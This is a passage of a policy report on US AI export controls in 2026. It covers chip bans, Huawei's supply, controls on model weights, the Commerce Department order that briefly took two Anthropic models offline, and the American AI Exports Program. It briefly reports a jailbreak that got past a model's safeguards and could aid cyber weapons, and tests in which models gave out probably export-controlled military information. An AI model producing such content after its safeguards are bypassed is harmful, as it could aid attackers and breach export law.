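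The final text of the defense bill, which the House had not voted on by December 8, would give Congress power over advanced chip exports. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Faisal reported that the ban would cover other countries of concern and chips of similar power from other companies.

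BIS already reviews license applications for Blackwell chips with a presumption of denial, so the ban would change little in ordinary licensing. Its main effect would be to stop a president from offering these chips to Beijing in a trade deal. If the bill became law in December 2026, the ban would last until about June 2028. The H200 would remain under case-by-case review.

A congressional right to review sales is weaker than a ban. If Congress has to pass a resolution to stop a sale, as it does with arms, the president can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

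The same defense bill includes the MATCH Act, which would push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. McGuire said negotiators had softened it, but that it would still bar the use of American technology in several critical tools that companies can now export there. The act is aimed at Huawei's ability to make chips, so even someone who wants to sell China more chips could support it.

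### What would separate the two readings

Huawei's prices and unsold stock would be the most useful evidence of whether American sales are replacing Chinese ones. They would be if Beijing released the H200s from Hong Kong and Huawei then had to cut prices or store unsold chips. If Huawei kept selling out at the same price, the American sales would mostly be adding to China's total supply of chips.

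Chinese companies' purchases would also help show whether Huawei has caught up with Nvidia, if Beijing let them choose freely. In the three months after Washington blocked the H20, they bought about $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips, often at high prices, which suggests that Ascend chips were not a good enough substitute. If the same companies turned down legal H200s in 2027 and ordered Ascends, that would suggest that Huawei had caught up, or that switching back to Nvidia had become too expensive.

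Researchers could better test whether controls on supply are working if they knew SMIC's monthly output of advanced wafers, the share of dies that work and how much high-bandwidth memory Chinese factories make. If chip output kept rising quickly after equipment sales stopped, the controls would be slowing China less than their supporters expect. If output stalled for lack of memory or tools while Chinese customers were waiting, Huawei's problem would be supply, and extra demand would not solve it soon.

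The November 2026 rule allows a comparison among Southeast Asian countries. Data center operators in Malaysia and Thailand now generally need a license to buy advanced American chips, while those in the Philippines, which BIS did not add to its list, are not subject to the new country requirement. If operators in Malaysia and Thailand order large numbers of Huawei's Ascend chips during 2027 and similar Philippine companies do not, refusing or delaying American sales will have helped Huawei abroad. The comparison is fair only if Huawei has enough chips to fill the orders.

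## Export controls on AI models

Chip limits can slow a foreign company trying to train its own model, but they don't control who may use a model an American company has already trained. The US government largely left that decision to the companies until June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic shut both down worldwide.

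### Weights, access and answers

A developer can export a model in three ways. It can send the weights to a computer abroad. It can keep the weights at home and let foreigners use the model over a network, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Or it can let a foreign user obtain controlled technical information from the model's output.

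Model weights fit export law best, because sending them abroad is much like sending a blueprint. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on weights wouldn't affect ordinary API users, who never receive them. But it could affect the developer's staff, because under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, unless the person is a US permanent resident.

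The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has traditionally not treated network access as an export. It issued opinions on cloud services in 2009 and 2014, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites another from 2011.

Export controls can apply to technical information whether a person or an AI model writes it. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover information needed to develop, produce or use controlled items, and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover the same kind of information for weapons. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute put straightforward questions to models from four leading American developers. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled under ITAR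 in at least one category of military equipment. The tests show that models can produce such information, but not how often. They also don't show how accurate it is, because the testers didn't build anything to check the answers.

The article argues that the exporter is probably the company that runs the model, even if a user tricks the model into answering. Compliance is difficult for the company because the same answer about a radar part might need no license for a Canadian in Canada but be forbidden for a Russian in Russia, and users can lie about who and where they are. Published information is exempt, but a model can combine public facts into something nobody has published, and a private reply to one user isn't a publication. When the article appeared, neither agency had issued authoritative guidance on these issues.

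### The Diffusion Rule's control on weights

The Diffusion Rule added model weights to the control list under the number 4E091. The entry covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

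A developer with 32,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about three months.

BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations because the weights of smaller models were already stored around the world, and foreign developers offered models of similar size to those. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make it much easier to carry out activities that threaten national security. Developers build in safeguards against requests for help with weapons, but someone who has the weights can remove those safeguards more easily.

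License applications for most destinations faced a presumption of denial. Companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 partner countries could use a license exception to store weights almost anywhere outside arms-embargoed countries, if they met security conditions. The control also applied to weights trained abroad on chips subject to US rules. An Indian company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips in Mumbai would have needed a US license to send the weights to an Emirati customer.

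The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted open-weight models from the controls. It knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged that for the time being their benefits to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, because anyone who might steal them could use the open model instead.

That second exemption would have loosened the control automatically as open models improved. Bloomfield and Gordon wrote in July 2026 that recent Chinese models trailed American ones by only a few months. If the best open models were that close, 4E091 would have covered little except the newest American releases.

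BIS never enforced the control on model weights, and its November 2026 rule deleted their entry, 4E091, from the control list, as Morrison Foerster notes. Controls on particular users and uses can still apply.

### The order to Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. By June it had two newer models, Mythos 5 and the widely available Fable 5. On June 12 the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

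The two sides disagree about what prompted the order. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Sacks said the jailbreak could help someone make a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

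On June 26 Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The approved organizations included American operators of critical infrastructure. In return, Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained offline. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them.

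### Was the order legal?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a kind of private notice that chipmakers sometimes receive about a customer. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a section of the EAR on items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

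Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that such users would get the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions being necessary (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). Both reports can be right if the letter named the risk but gave no evidence for it.

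Mayer Brown describes several weaknesses in the legal case. The letter treats a whole model as controlled technology but doesn't identify which controlled items it helps people make or use. It treats API access as an export, contrary to BIS's three opinions. And it relies on a provision about particular countries to restrict every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons.

Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible. He suggests that answers useful for cyberattacks might themselves count as controlled technology, which would avoid the question of whether access is an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog replies that the letter licensed the models and did not mention individual answers.

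BIS's later conduct also weakens the argument, because its November rule on Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries still did not declare remote access an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the June order in court, but the government withdrew the order so quickly that the court may never rule on these questions.

### The voluntary testing framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models. Under the order, a developer can let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The government uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

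The framework and the June letter have different legal bases. Testing under the framework is voluntary, but Anthropic faced civil and criminal penalties if it ignored the letter. The testing is meant to happen before release and concerns what a model can do, whereas the letter applied to models already in use and depended on the user's nationality.

In practice the two are harder to separate. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on June 26, and the administration approved a broad launch in early July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies can hardly refuse such requests after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The timing supports this, although OpenAI may also have wanted the government's help in finding problems. The think tank, a frequent critic of the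 administration, accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), outsiders still didn't know in October which models it covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. So a British agency that wants to test an American model before release might not be able to find out whether the developer may provide it.

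### Can a license stop a copy?

The case for controlling models follows from the case for controlling chips, because a foreign army that obtains a model's weights needs only enough chips to run the model, far fewer than the tens of thousands used to train it.

Licenses can limit how many sites hold a model's weights and require those sites to protect them. If each site had a 1 percent chance of a theft in a given year, independent of the others, the annual chance of at least one theft would be 1 percent with one site and nearly 10 percent with ten. These figures are invented, but they show why BIS tied its license exception to security conditions. Critics object that weights are too easy to copy and that license requirements don't stop thieves, which is a good argument against relying on licenses alone.

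This reasoning doesn't help once a developer publishes its weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious chokepoint, since users need them to run a large model. A ban on publishing weights would be harder to defend in court. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech and proposes building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

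### Chinese open models

US export controls can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its own model, and the voluntary framework doesn't cover Chinese models either. An article in Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 61 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models. Their share of the service's traffic had been below 2 percent in late 2024. If foreigners can download a good substitute, a control on American models mainly drives customers away from American companies.

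However, OpenRouter's figures measure popularity, and customers may choose a weaker model because it is cheap. Even a few months' lead can be valuable in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the stronger model to find and fix flaws before attackers have one as good. The partial release of Mythos 5 to infrastructure operators served this purpose.

The argument works only if the restricted model can do something dangerous that freely available ones can't. Anthropic denied that this was true of the flaws found in June. The government could test such claims by giving the restricted model and the best open models the same hacking tasks. If the open models did equally well, the control would not give defenders any extra time.

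### Orders without published rules

The June order also worried people who support controls in principle. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the government has no standard process for judging a model's risks and no proportionate remedies. Bloomfield and Gordon observe that the order halted Anthropic's sales of the models everywhere, whereas chip controls mainly reduce companies' sales in China. The order also gave foreign buyers a new reason to hesitate over the American models that the US government promotes in full-stack packages.

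BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). An ordinary chip export application can go to four departments. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Some observers suspected retaliation because the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year.

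BIS can issue a public rule that takes effect immediately and doesn't describe the jailbreak. Such a rule would address two arguments that defenders of the order could make, that officials had to act quickly and that publishing details of a jailbreak would help attackers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could put models above stated technical limits into a temporary category on the control list, so that every developer would know what the government considers dangerous.

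A narrower order might also have kept the models online. If Lutnick had required licenses only for users in China, Russia and the other countries that the military-intelligence provision covers, Anthropic could have blocked customers by location, which is easier to check than nationality. Some users would have disguised their location, but hospitals and software companies in other countries would have kept their access.

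## Full-stack export packages and faster licensing

Five months after cutting off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, the Commerce Department chose 33 consortia of companies to promote to foreign buyers. Each consortium offers a full-stack package of chips, data tools, models, security and applications that a foreign government or company can buy as one system. Through the AI Exports Program, now officially the American SI Exports Program, the department promotes these packages abroad, refers their sellers to federal lenders and prioritizes their export license applications.

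### The executive order and the call for proposals

President Trump created the program in Executive Order 14320, signed on July 23, 2025 (Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025)). He wanted to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on AI from "our adversaries". Companies' proposals had to cover all five layers, name target countries, and explain who would build, own and operate the data centers. Companies also had to comply with existing export controls, which the order left unchanged.

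In October 2025 the Commerce Department published 28 questions in the Federal Register (2025) about how to run the program, including whether to create a "trusted partner" status for foreign countries and companies. It received 238 comments. Its call for proposals, open from April 1 to June 30, 2026, did not include a trusted partner status.

The rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team that doesn't need a buyer when it applies. Its leader, called the anchor member, must be an American company without a foreign parent. The rules on where the other suppliers and their products come from differ by layer of the AI stack.

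| Layer | Examples | Rule on origin |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, cloud services, networking | At least 51 percent American content by value, with exceptions |
| Data | Tools for collecting and labeling data | No suppliers from countries of concern |
| Models | Large general models or specialized ones | At least 51 percent American ownership, with exceptions |
| Security | Protection for models, data and equipment | No suppliers from countries of concern |
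| Applications | Software for hospitals, schools, farms or tax offices | No suppliers from countries of concern |

The countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Maduro-era Venezuela, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Hong Kong and Macau count as part of China.

Under the hardware rule, only value from manufacturing in the United States counts as American. Suppose a package includes $60 million of processors made in Taiwan and $40 million of American-made servers and cooling equipment. The American share of the hardware is about 40 percent, even if Nvidia designed the processors in California. The consortium can still win approval, because the Commerce Department treats the 51 percent threshold as a presumption and can make exceptions. A strict minimum would have suited the program poorly, because it is meant to sell American chips and TSMC makes most of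 them in Taiwan.

The rule on AI models has an exception for open-weight models. A consortium could offer a French open-weight model if an American company installed, adapted, secured and supported it, but it could not offer one from DeepSeek or Alibaba. Many American companies build on Chinese open models, but the call for proposals does not specify how much they would have to change one before it counted as American. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) concludes that the department designed the call to move companies away from Chinese AI. The law firm expects this to affect the industry beyond the consortia.

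Foreign companies can join a consortium. An Indian maker of medical software, for example, could supply the applications in a package for Kenya. In exceptional cases, the Commerce Department can let a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" be the main hardware supplier or provide the models, but only in a package for its home country. The French developer Mistral could therefore provide a closed model for France but not for Senegal.

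### How the Commerce Department chooses

The Secretary of Commerce decides whether a package is in the national interest, after consulting the Departments of State, War (the administration's name for Defense) and Energy and the White House science office. Officials consider whether the proposal follows the rules and advances the executive order's goals, how it handles national security risks, and how good its cybersecurity is. They don't score or rank proposals, and they can approve any number.

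The Commerce Department gave itself about three weeks to check that an application was complete and another 60 days to decide. On that schedule, a complete application filed on the last day should have had an answer by about September 19. The department announced its choices about two months after that, on November 16, though requests for more information may explain some of the delay.

### Priority for licenses

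A designated package can receive one or more of four benefits: introductions to foreign officials and support for its bids, a place at government events, priority in export licensing, and priority when Commerce refers companies to federal lenders. Officials decide case by case which of these serve the national interest.

Designation does not change the standard for granting a license. If a Saudi company orders chips through a designated package, the seller still needs a license, and officials can still refuse it under the same policy. Commerce states in the call that designation does not guarantee approval, and promises only "prioritized review processes" where law and agency procedure permit them. The program's website, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, also offers "prioritized processing" at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

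Designation may still informally help a package get export licenses. Commerce consults State, Defense and Energy about each package, and the same departments can vote on its license applications. An official who has endorsed a package may be reluctant to refuse its first export, especially after an American ambassador has promoted it to the buyer.

The value of priority licensing depends on how long other applicants wait. Under the export regulations, the government should decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for certain information or assurances. BIS took an average of 38 days across all products in fiscal year 2023, according to Reuters. In August 2025, Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stalled. Licenses for large AI projects can take much longer. G42 and Humain got their large licenses six months after the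 Gulf announcements of May 2025, although some of that time was spent negotiating terms.

Giving some license applications priority makes the others wait longer. If a team of officials decides ten applications a week and has 100 waiting, a new applicant waits about ten weeks. If 20 applications from designated packages go to the front, those take two weeks at most, and everyone else waits two weeks longer. Because the team still decides ten a week, only more staff or less work per application would shorten the average wait.

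Many packages won't need a chip license. Exporters can send advanced chips to most buyers in Poland or India without one, and companies on the United Arab Emirates (UAE) list don't need one in that country. The November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security made priority more useful in Malaysia and the four other countries it added, but mainly for buyers who want to own the machines. The seller needs a license if a Malaysian ministry buys a rack of servers, but generally not if Microsoft puts the same rack in its own data center in Johor and sells the ministry a cloud service.

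### The first 33 packages

Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department selected 33 consortia. Several companies lead more than one consortium, so the 33 have only 19 anchor members. These include Microsoft, IBM, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). Armada (2026), which describes itself as a "Sovereign SI Infrastructure company", announced that it also leads a consortium.

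Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, leads another consortium. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the consortium's package runs on Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud system, and uses Informatica to manage data. Customers can use the Agentforce platform to run AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps, on Salesforce's own xGen models or on other companies' models. For instance, a foreign tax office could use agents to answer taxpayers' questions and use Informatica to control which records the agents may read.

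Stan describes the underlying infrastructure as American. If the servers stay in the United States, Salesforce exports no chips and needs no chip license that BIS could speed up. The company's technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. It may still benefit from an ambassador's introduction where it is unknown, but it needs that help less than a start-up with no foreign customers does.

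None of the 33 designations came with an export contract. The largest recent sale of chips to a new partner came through an agreement between governments. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the department agreed with Qatar's government in November to allow exports of advanced semiconductors worth tens of billions of dollars. The department did not present the deal as an order for one of the packages. So the administration is negotiating very large chip sales with one country at a time while it offers standard packages to everyone else.

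Commerce was due to open a second route on November 30, for "on-demand" consortia that form around a particular deal and have to supply only the layers the buyer wants. For example, one could form to supply a model and an application to a hospital group that already has servers. Buyers of the pre-set packages can also order some layers and leave out the rest.

### Federal money

Cheaper finance could matter more to some buyers than a faster license. Suppose an Indonesian hospital group wants to borrow $50 million for an American system, and local banks charge 12 percent interest. If a US government guarantee lets it borrow at 7 percent, it saves $2.5 million in interest in the first year. That could make the American system cheaper overall than a Chinese one with a lower price.

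The executive order lists the federal financing tools available. The Export-Import Bank can lend to foreign buyers and guarantee other lenders' loans. The International Development Finance Corporation can invest in a project or insure it against political risks such as expropriation. The Trade and Development Agency can pay for feasibility studies. In May 2026, the Export-Import Bank launched ExportAI, an initiative to finance packages that Commerce has designated, according to Pillsbury.

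Nobody has set aside a fixed sum for the program. The Export-Import Bank had about $100 billion left to lend in September 2025, but its chair planned to use it for critical minerals, nuclear energy and natural gas. The International Development Finance Corporation can invest up to $205 billion over six years but has never committed more than $12 billion in one year. At that pace, its commitments for all purposes would total $72 billion over six years. The America First Policy Institute, which collected these figures, wants the president or Congress to reserve about $75 billion of the two agencies' combined financing limits for AI packages.

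The institute cites research that each dollar of Export-Import Bank support causes $4.50 of additional American exports. At that rate, $25 billion in loans for AI would add about $112 billion in exports. But the estimate is based on exports in general. When Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a loan that helps an Indonesian buyer may leave fewer chips for a Brazilian one and barely change total exports. The estimate probably applies better to software loans, because a company can supply software to another customer without running out.

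### Security in return for speed

The program requires few specific security measures. Applicants must describe how they will protect data and systems, which American or comparable cybersecurity standards they will follow, and how they comply with export controls. Commerce does not require location checks or set a standard for guards and locked server halls. BIS can add such conditions to a license, but only when the exporter needs one.

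Three think tanks that support the program have proposed firmer conditions.

| Think tank | Countries to concentrate on | Security conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | "Swing markets" that companies may neglect | Safeguards that depend on what a company supplies |
| FDD | Close allies that protect their own technology | Federal physical and cyber standards, and disclosure of foreign owners |
| America First Policy Institute | Foreign markets generally, with more scrutiny where diversion is likely | Location checks, customer screening and checks on how customers use the chips |

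*Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes the most flexible approach, which is to match safeguards to a company's place in the stack. A company that runs 10,000 chips in Jakarta would face demanding rules, while one that sells a translation app would not need physical security but might have to protect its users' data. This would keep small suppliers in the program, but Commerce would have to write several sets of rules.

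The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set physical and cybersecurity standards and revise them as threats change. Besides the data center, the standards would cover contractors' systems and communications links, because Chinese hackers have targeted both. FDD also wants the buyer's country reviewed, including how it screens foreign investment and whether its export controls match American ones. The review would include campus security, since universities do AI research. Few of the contested markets would pass this review quickly, so FDD's version would mainly serve countries that already buy American technology.

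The America First Policy Institute has the most detailed plan. Commerce would approve packages containing controlled chips only if BIS could verify the chips' locations using data in a standard, searchable digital format. Data centers with computing power equal to at least 1,000 H100s would have to verify who their large customers were and agree not to serve Chinese companies. The institute cites two arrangements it wants to prevent, both legal at the time: a Chinese company bought access to 2,304 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, and ByteDance has used a Malaysian data center with 36,000.

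The institute would also check how customers use the chips. By measuring traffic between servers, an operator could notice if a customer who rented chips to run a chatbot began training a model on them. Patterns of electricity use might give similar clues. A stronger check would be to rerun randomly chosen parts of a job and compare the results, but whoever does this may have to see the customer's data and code.

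Conditions like these could shorten the queue as well as improve security. Suppose officials spend 30 hours on each application, including 20 on the operator's owners, buildings and customer checks. If a consortium passes those 20 hours of review once a year, its later applications take ten hours each, and the same staff can handle three times as many. The Diffusion Rule's validated end user program went further and let vetted data centers receive chips without separate licenses. Moving an application up the queue doesn't by itself reduce the work, because officials still have to ask every question.

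But faster licensing is a weak incentive for companies that don't need a license. OpenAI can already import chips to Abu Dhabi without one, so it has no reason to accept random checks on its customers' work there in return for faster licensing. For exports like this, Commerce would have to offer loans or diplomatic help, or impose a new license requirement.

The America First Policy Institute suggests making chip exporters work through full-stack consortia in countries where diversion is likely. American companies would then operate the systems, which should make diversion harder, and American model developers would gain customers. But a Malaysian university that wanted only chips might have to accept a package built around someone else's models. CNAS would rather let suppliers join in a modular way and use common technical standards, so that buyers can replace one part without replacing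 everything. More buyers would accept that offer, but American control of each system would be looser.

### Would the deals have happened anyway?

Before applications closed, Winter-Levy and Tawil warned in Just Security's *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that American companies might have made most of the sales credited to the program without it. The first project marketed under the program was a data center in South Korea, a close ally whose companies already buy from American suppliers.

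They blamed the call for proposals, in which Commerce named no priority countries and left companies to explain why their chosen markets mattered. Commerce described its four criteria in fewer than 70 words and never defined the national interest. A company could reasonably propose the countries where it already expected to sell.

Commerce gave some guidance in its call for proposals. A proposal generally has a stronger case if buyers in the target market want AI, are choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern, and might listen to the US government. These criteria describe a contested market fairly well, but Commerce kept the right to approve packages for any country, and companies can't tell from the criteria whether officials care more about Indonesia or Brazil.

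Winter-Levy and Tawil propose that Commerce publish a list of large countries that might otherwise come to depend on Chinese systems. Each applicant would name the obstacle blocking a deal and explain which form of government help would remove it. For example, a company might have a buyer in Vietnam but no bank willing to insure the loan. Commerce could then check whether the obstacle was real. A company that could not name an obstacle would probably make the sale without help.

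In December 2025, CNAS had similarly advised the government to spend public money only on strategically important exports that the market would not deliver. FDD's priority for allies is harder to reconcile with this advice. American companies already sell in Japan and South Korea with little help, for the same reasons that these countries are safer places for advanced chips.

Commerce has good reasons to support a few deals that would have happened anyway. It needs early successes to make the program credible, and a working system in Seoul could be a demonstration for buyers in Manila. Government backing can also improve a sale that was already likely, for instance by adding customer checks. Winter-Levy and Tawil acknowledge a problem with their test, which is that deals that can't happen without government help are the most likely to be "white elephants", expensive projects with no sustainable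 business behind them.

### What foreign governments want

Many governments want American AI without appearing to depend on Washington. Winter-Levy and Tawil cite France, which put its national Health Data Hub on Microsoft's cloud. Critics objected for years that the US government might get access to the data, and France switched to a French supplier. No American official had promoted that contract as part of a national program. A package with the Commerce Department's name on it could be easier for such critics to attack.

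The administration has tried to address this fear. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, called the offer a "trusted, sovereign AI stack". The national champion rule gives a foreign government some chance to include its own chip or model company. But the company can take that role only in its home country and with Washington's permission, so it gets no help becoming an exporter.

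The June order to Anthropic also made claims of "sovereign" AI harder to believe. Customers outside the United States lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days because of a decision their governments had no part in. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep using it after such an order, though it may lose technical support and updates. Governments worried about another shutdown may therefore prefer a package that includes a model they can run themselves. Commerce allows such packages, and CNAS wants the program to engage directly with these concerns.

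Winter-Levy and Tawil propose giving the buyer more control over the choice of supplier. The buyer's government would describe what it needed, and Commerce and the Trade and Development Agency would turn this into a request for bids from American companies. The buyer would choose the winning bid, and federal lenders would then support the winner. With ready-made packages, companies design the products before they hear from the customer. The on-demand route is closer to this proposal, but the companies still form the team and apply.

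### Chinese packages

The Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei already sell "AI in a box" packages, which, according to CNAS, they advertise as combining Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud services and trained models. These packages suit a provincial government or a school system with few engineers, because the supplier has already made the parts work together. CNAS also reports that Chinese open-weight models outperform American ones in many languages, including less widely spoken ones.

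The Chinese government helps promote Chinese AI. More than 10 percent of Chinese embassy announcements in 2025 concerned AI cooperation, up from 2 percent in 2022, according to research cited by the America First Policy Institute. Chinese suppliers can also combine AI with telephone networks and other infrastructure, with state backing that few American companies can match. Winter-Levy and Tawil compare this to the spread of Chinese 5G equipment, which many developing countries bought before the United States had a comparable offer.

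Huawei's chip shortage limits the large projects it can supply, but small boxes need few chips. If each box held eight, Huawei could ship 1,000 boxes with 8,000 chips, a little over 1 percent of the 600,000 Ascend 910Cs it reportedly planned to make in 2026. Those boxes could equip 1,000 hospitals or town halls, whose staff would then learn to use Chinese systems, though they would not compete with a campus in Abu Dhabi. American packages for the same customers would need to be cheap and easy to install, and chip performance would matter less.

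Because of the shortage, CNAS concludes that the United States should keep strict controls on exports of chips and chipmaking machines to China while promoting American packages elsewhere. It warns that large sales of chips like the H200 to China would free Chinese chips for export, though that is unlikely while Chinese companies want more chips than they can get.

### Measuring what the program adds

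Counting supported deals can't show whether the support mattered. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credits the department's Advocacy Center, which lobbies foreign governments for American bidders in many industries, with $383 billion of deals since January 2025. The figure for the same part of the Biden administration was $73.4 billion. The increase could mean that officials became much more persuasive, or that they supported bigger deals or more deals that were already close to signing.

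A better measure compares buyers who received attention with similar buyers who didn't. Suppose officials promote a package in 20 countries and buyers sign in 12 of them, while buyers sign in nine of 20 similar countries without promotion. The promotion appears to have added three of the 12 sales. With so few countries, that difference could be due to luck, so Commerce would need to combine results from many packages.

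Comparing the 33 chosen consortia with the applicants Commerce turned down would be misleading, since Commerce presumably chose stronger teams that would have sold more anyway. In a scored competition, researchers can instead compare applicants just above and just below the cutoff, who are nearly equal, but Commerce doesn't rank proposals, so there is no cutoff.

Commerce could test whether its promotion increases sales of the export packages. The International Trade Administration operates in 80 markets, which with 33 packages makes 2,640 combinations of package and market, more than any staff could promote at once. Among combinations they consider equally important, officials could draw lots to decide which to promote first, then compare sales of those with sales of the rest a year later.

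Large deals are too few for statistical analysis, so before offering help, officials could record what is blocking each sale, who the rival bidders are, and when the buyer expects to decide. If a Philippine telephone company was about to sign with Huawei because it couldn't finance an American system, and it chose the American one after receiving a federal loan guarantee, the sale probably wouldn't have happened without the guarantee. If the company had already picked Microsoft and the guarantee only lowered its interest payments, taxpayers took on risk without producing an additional sale.
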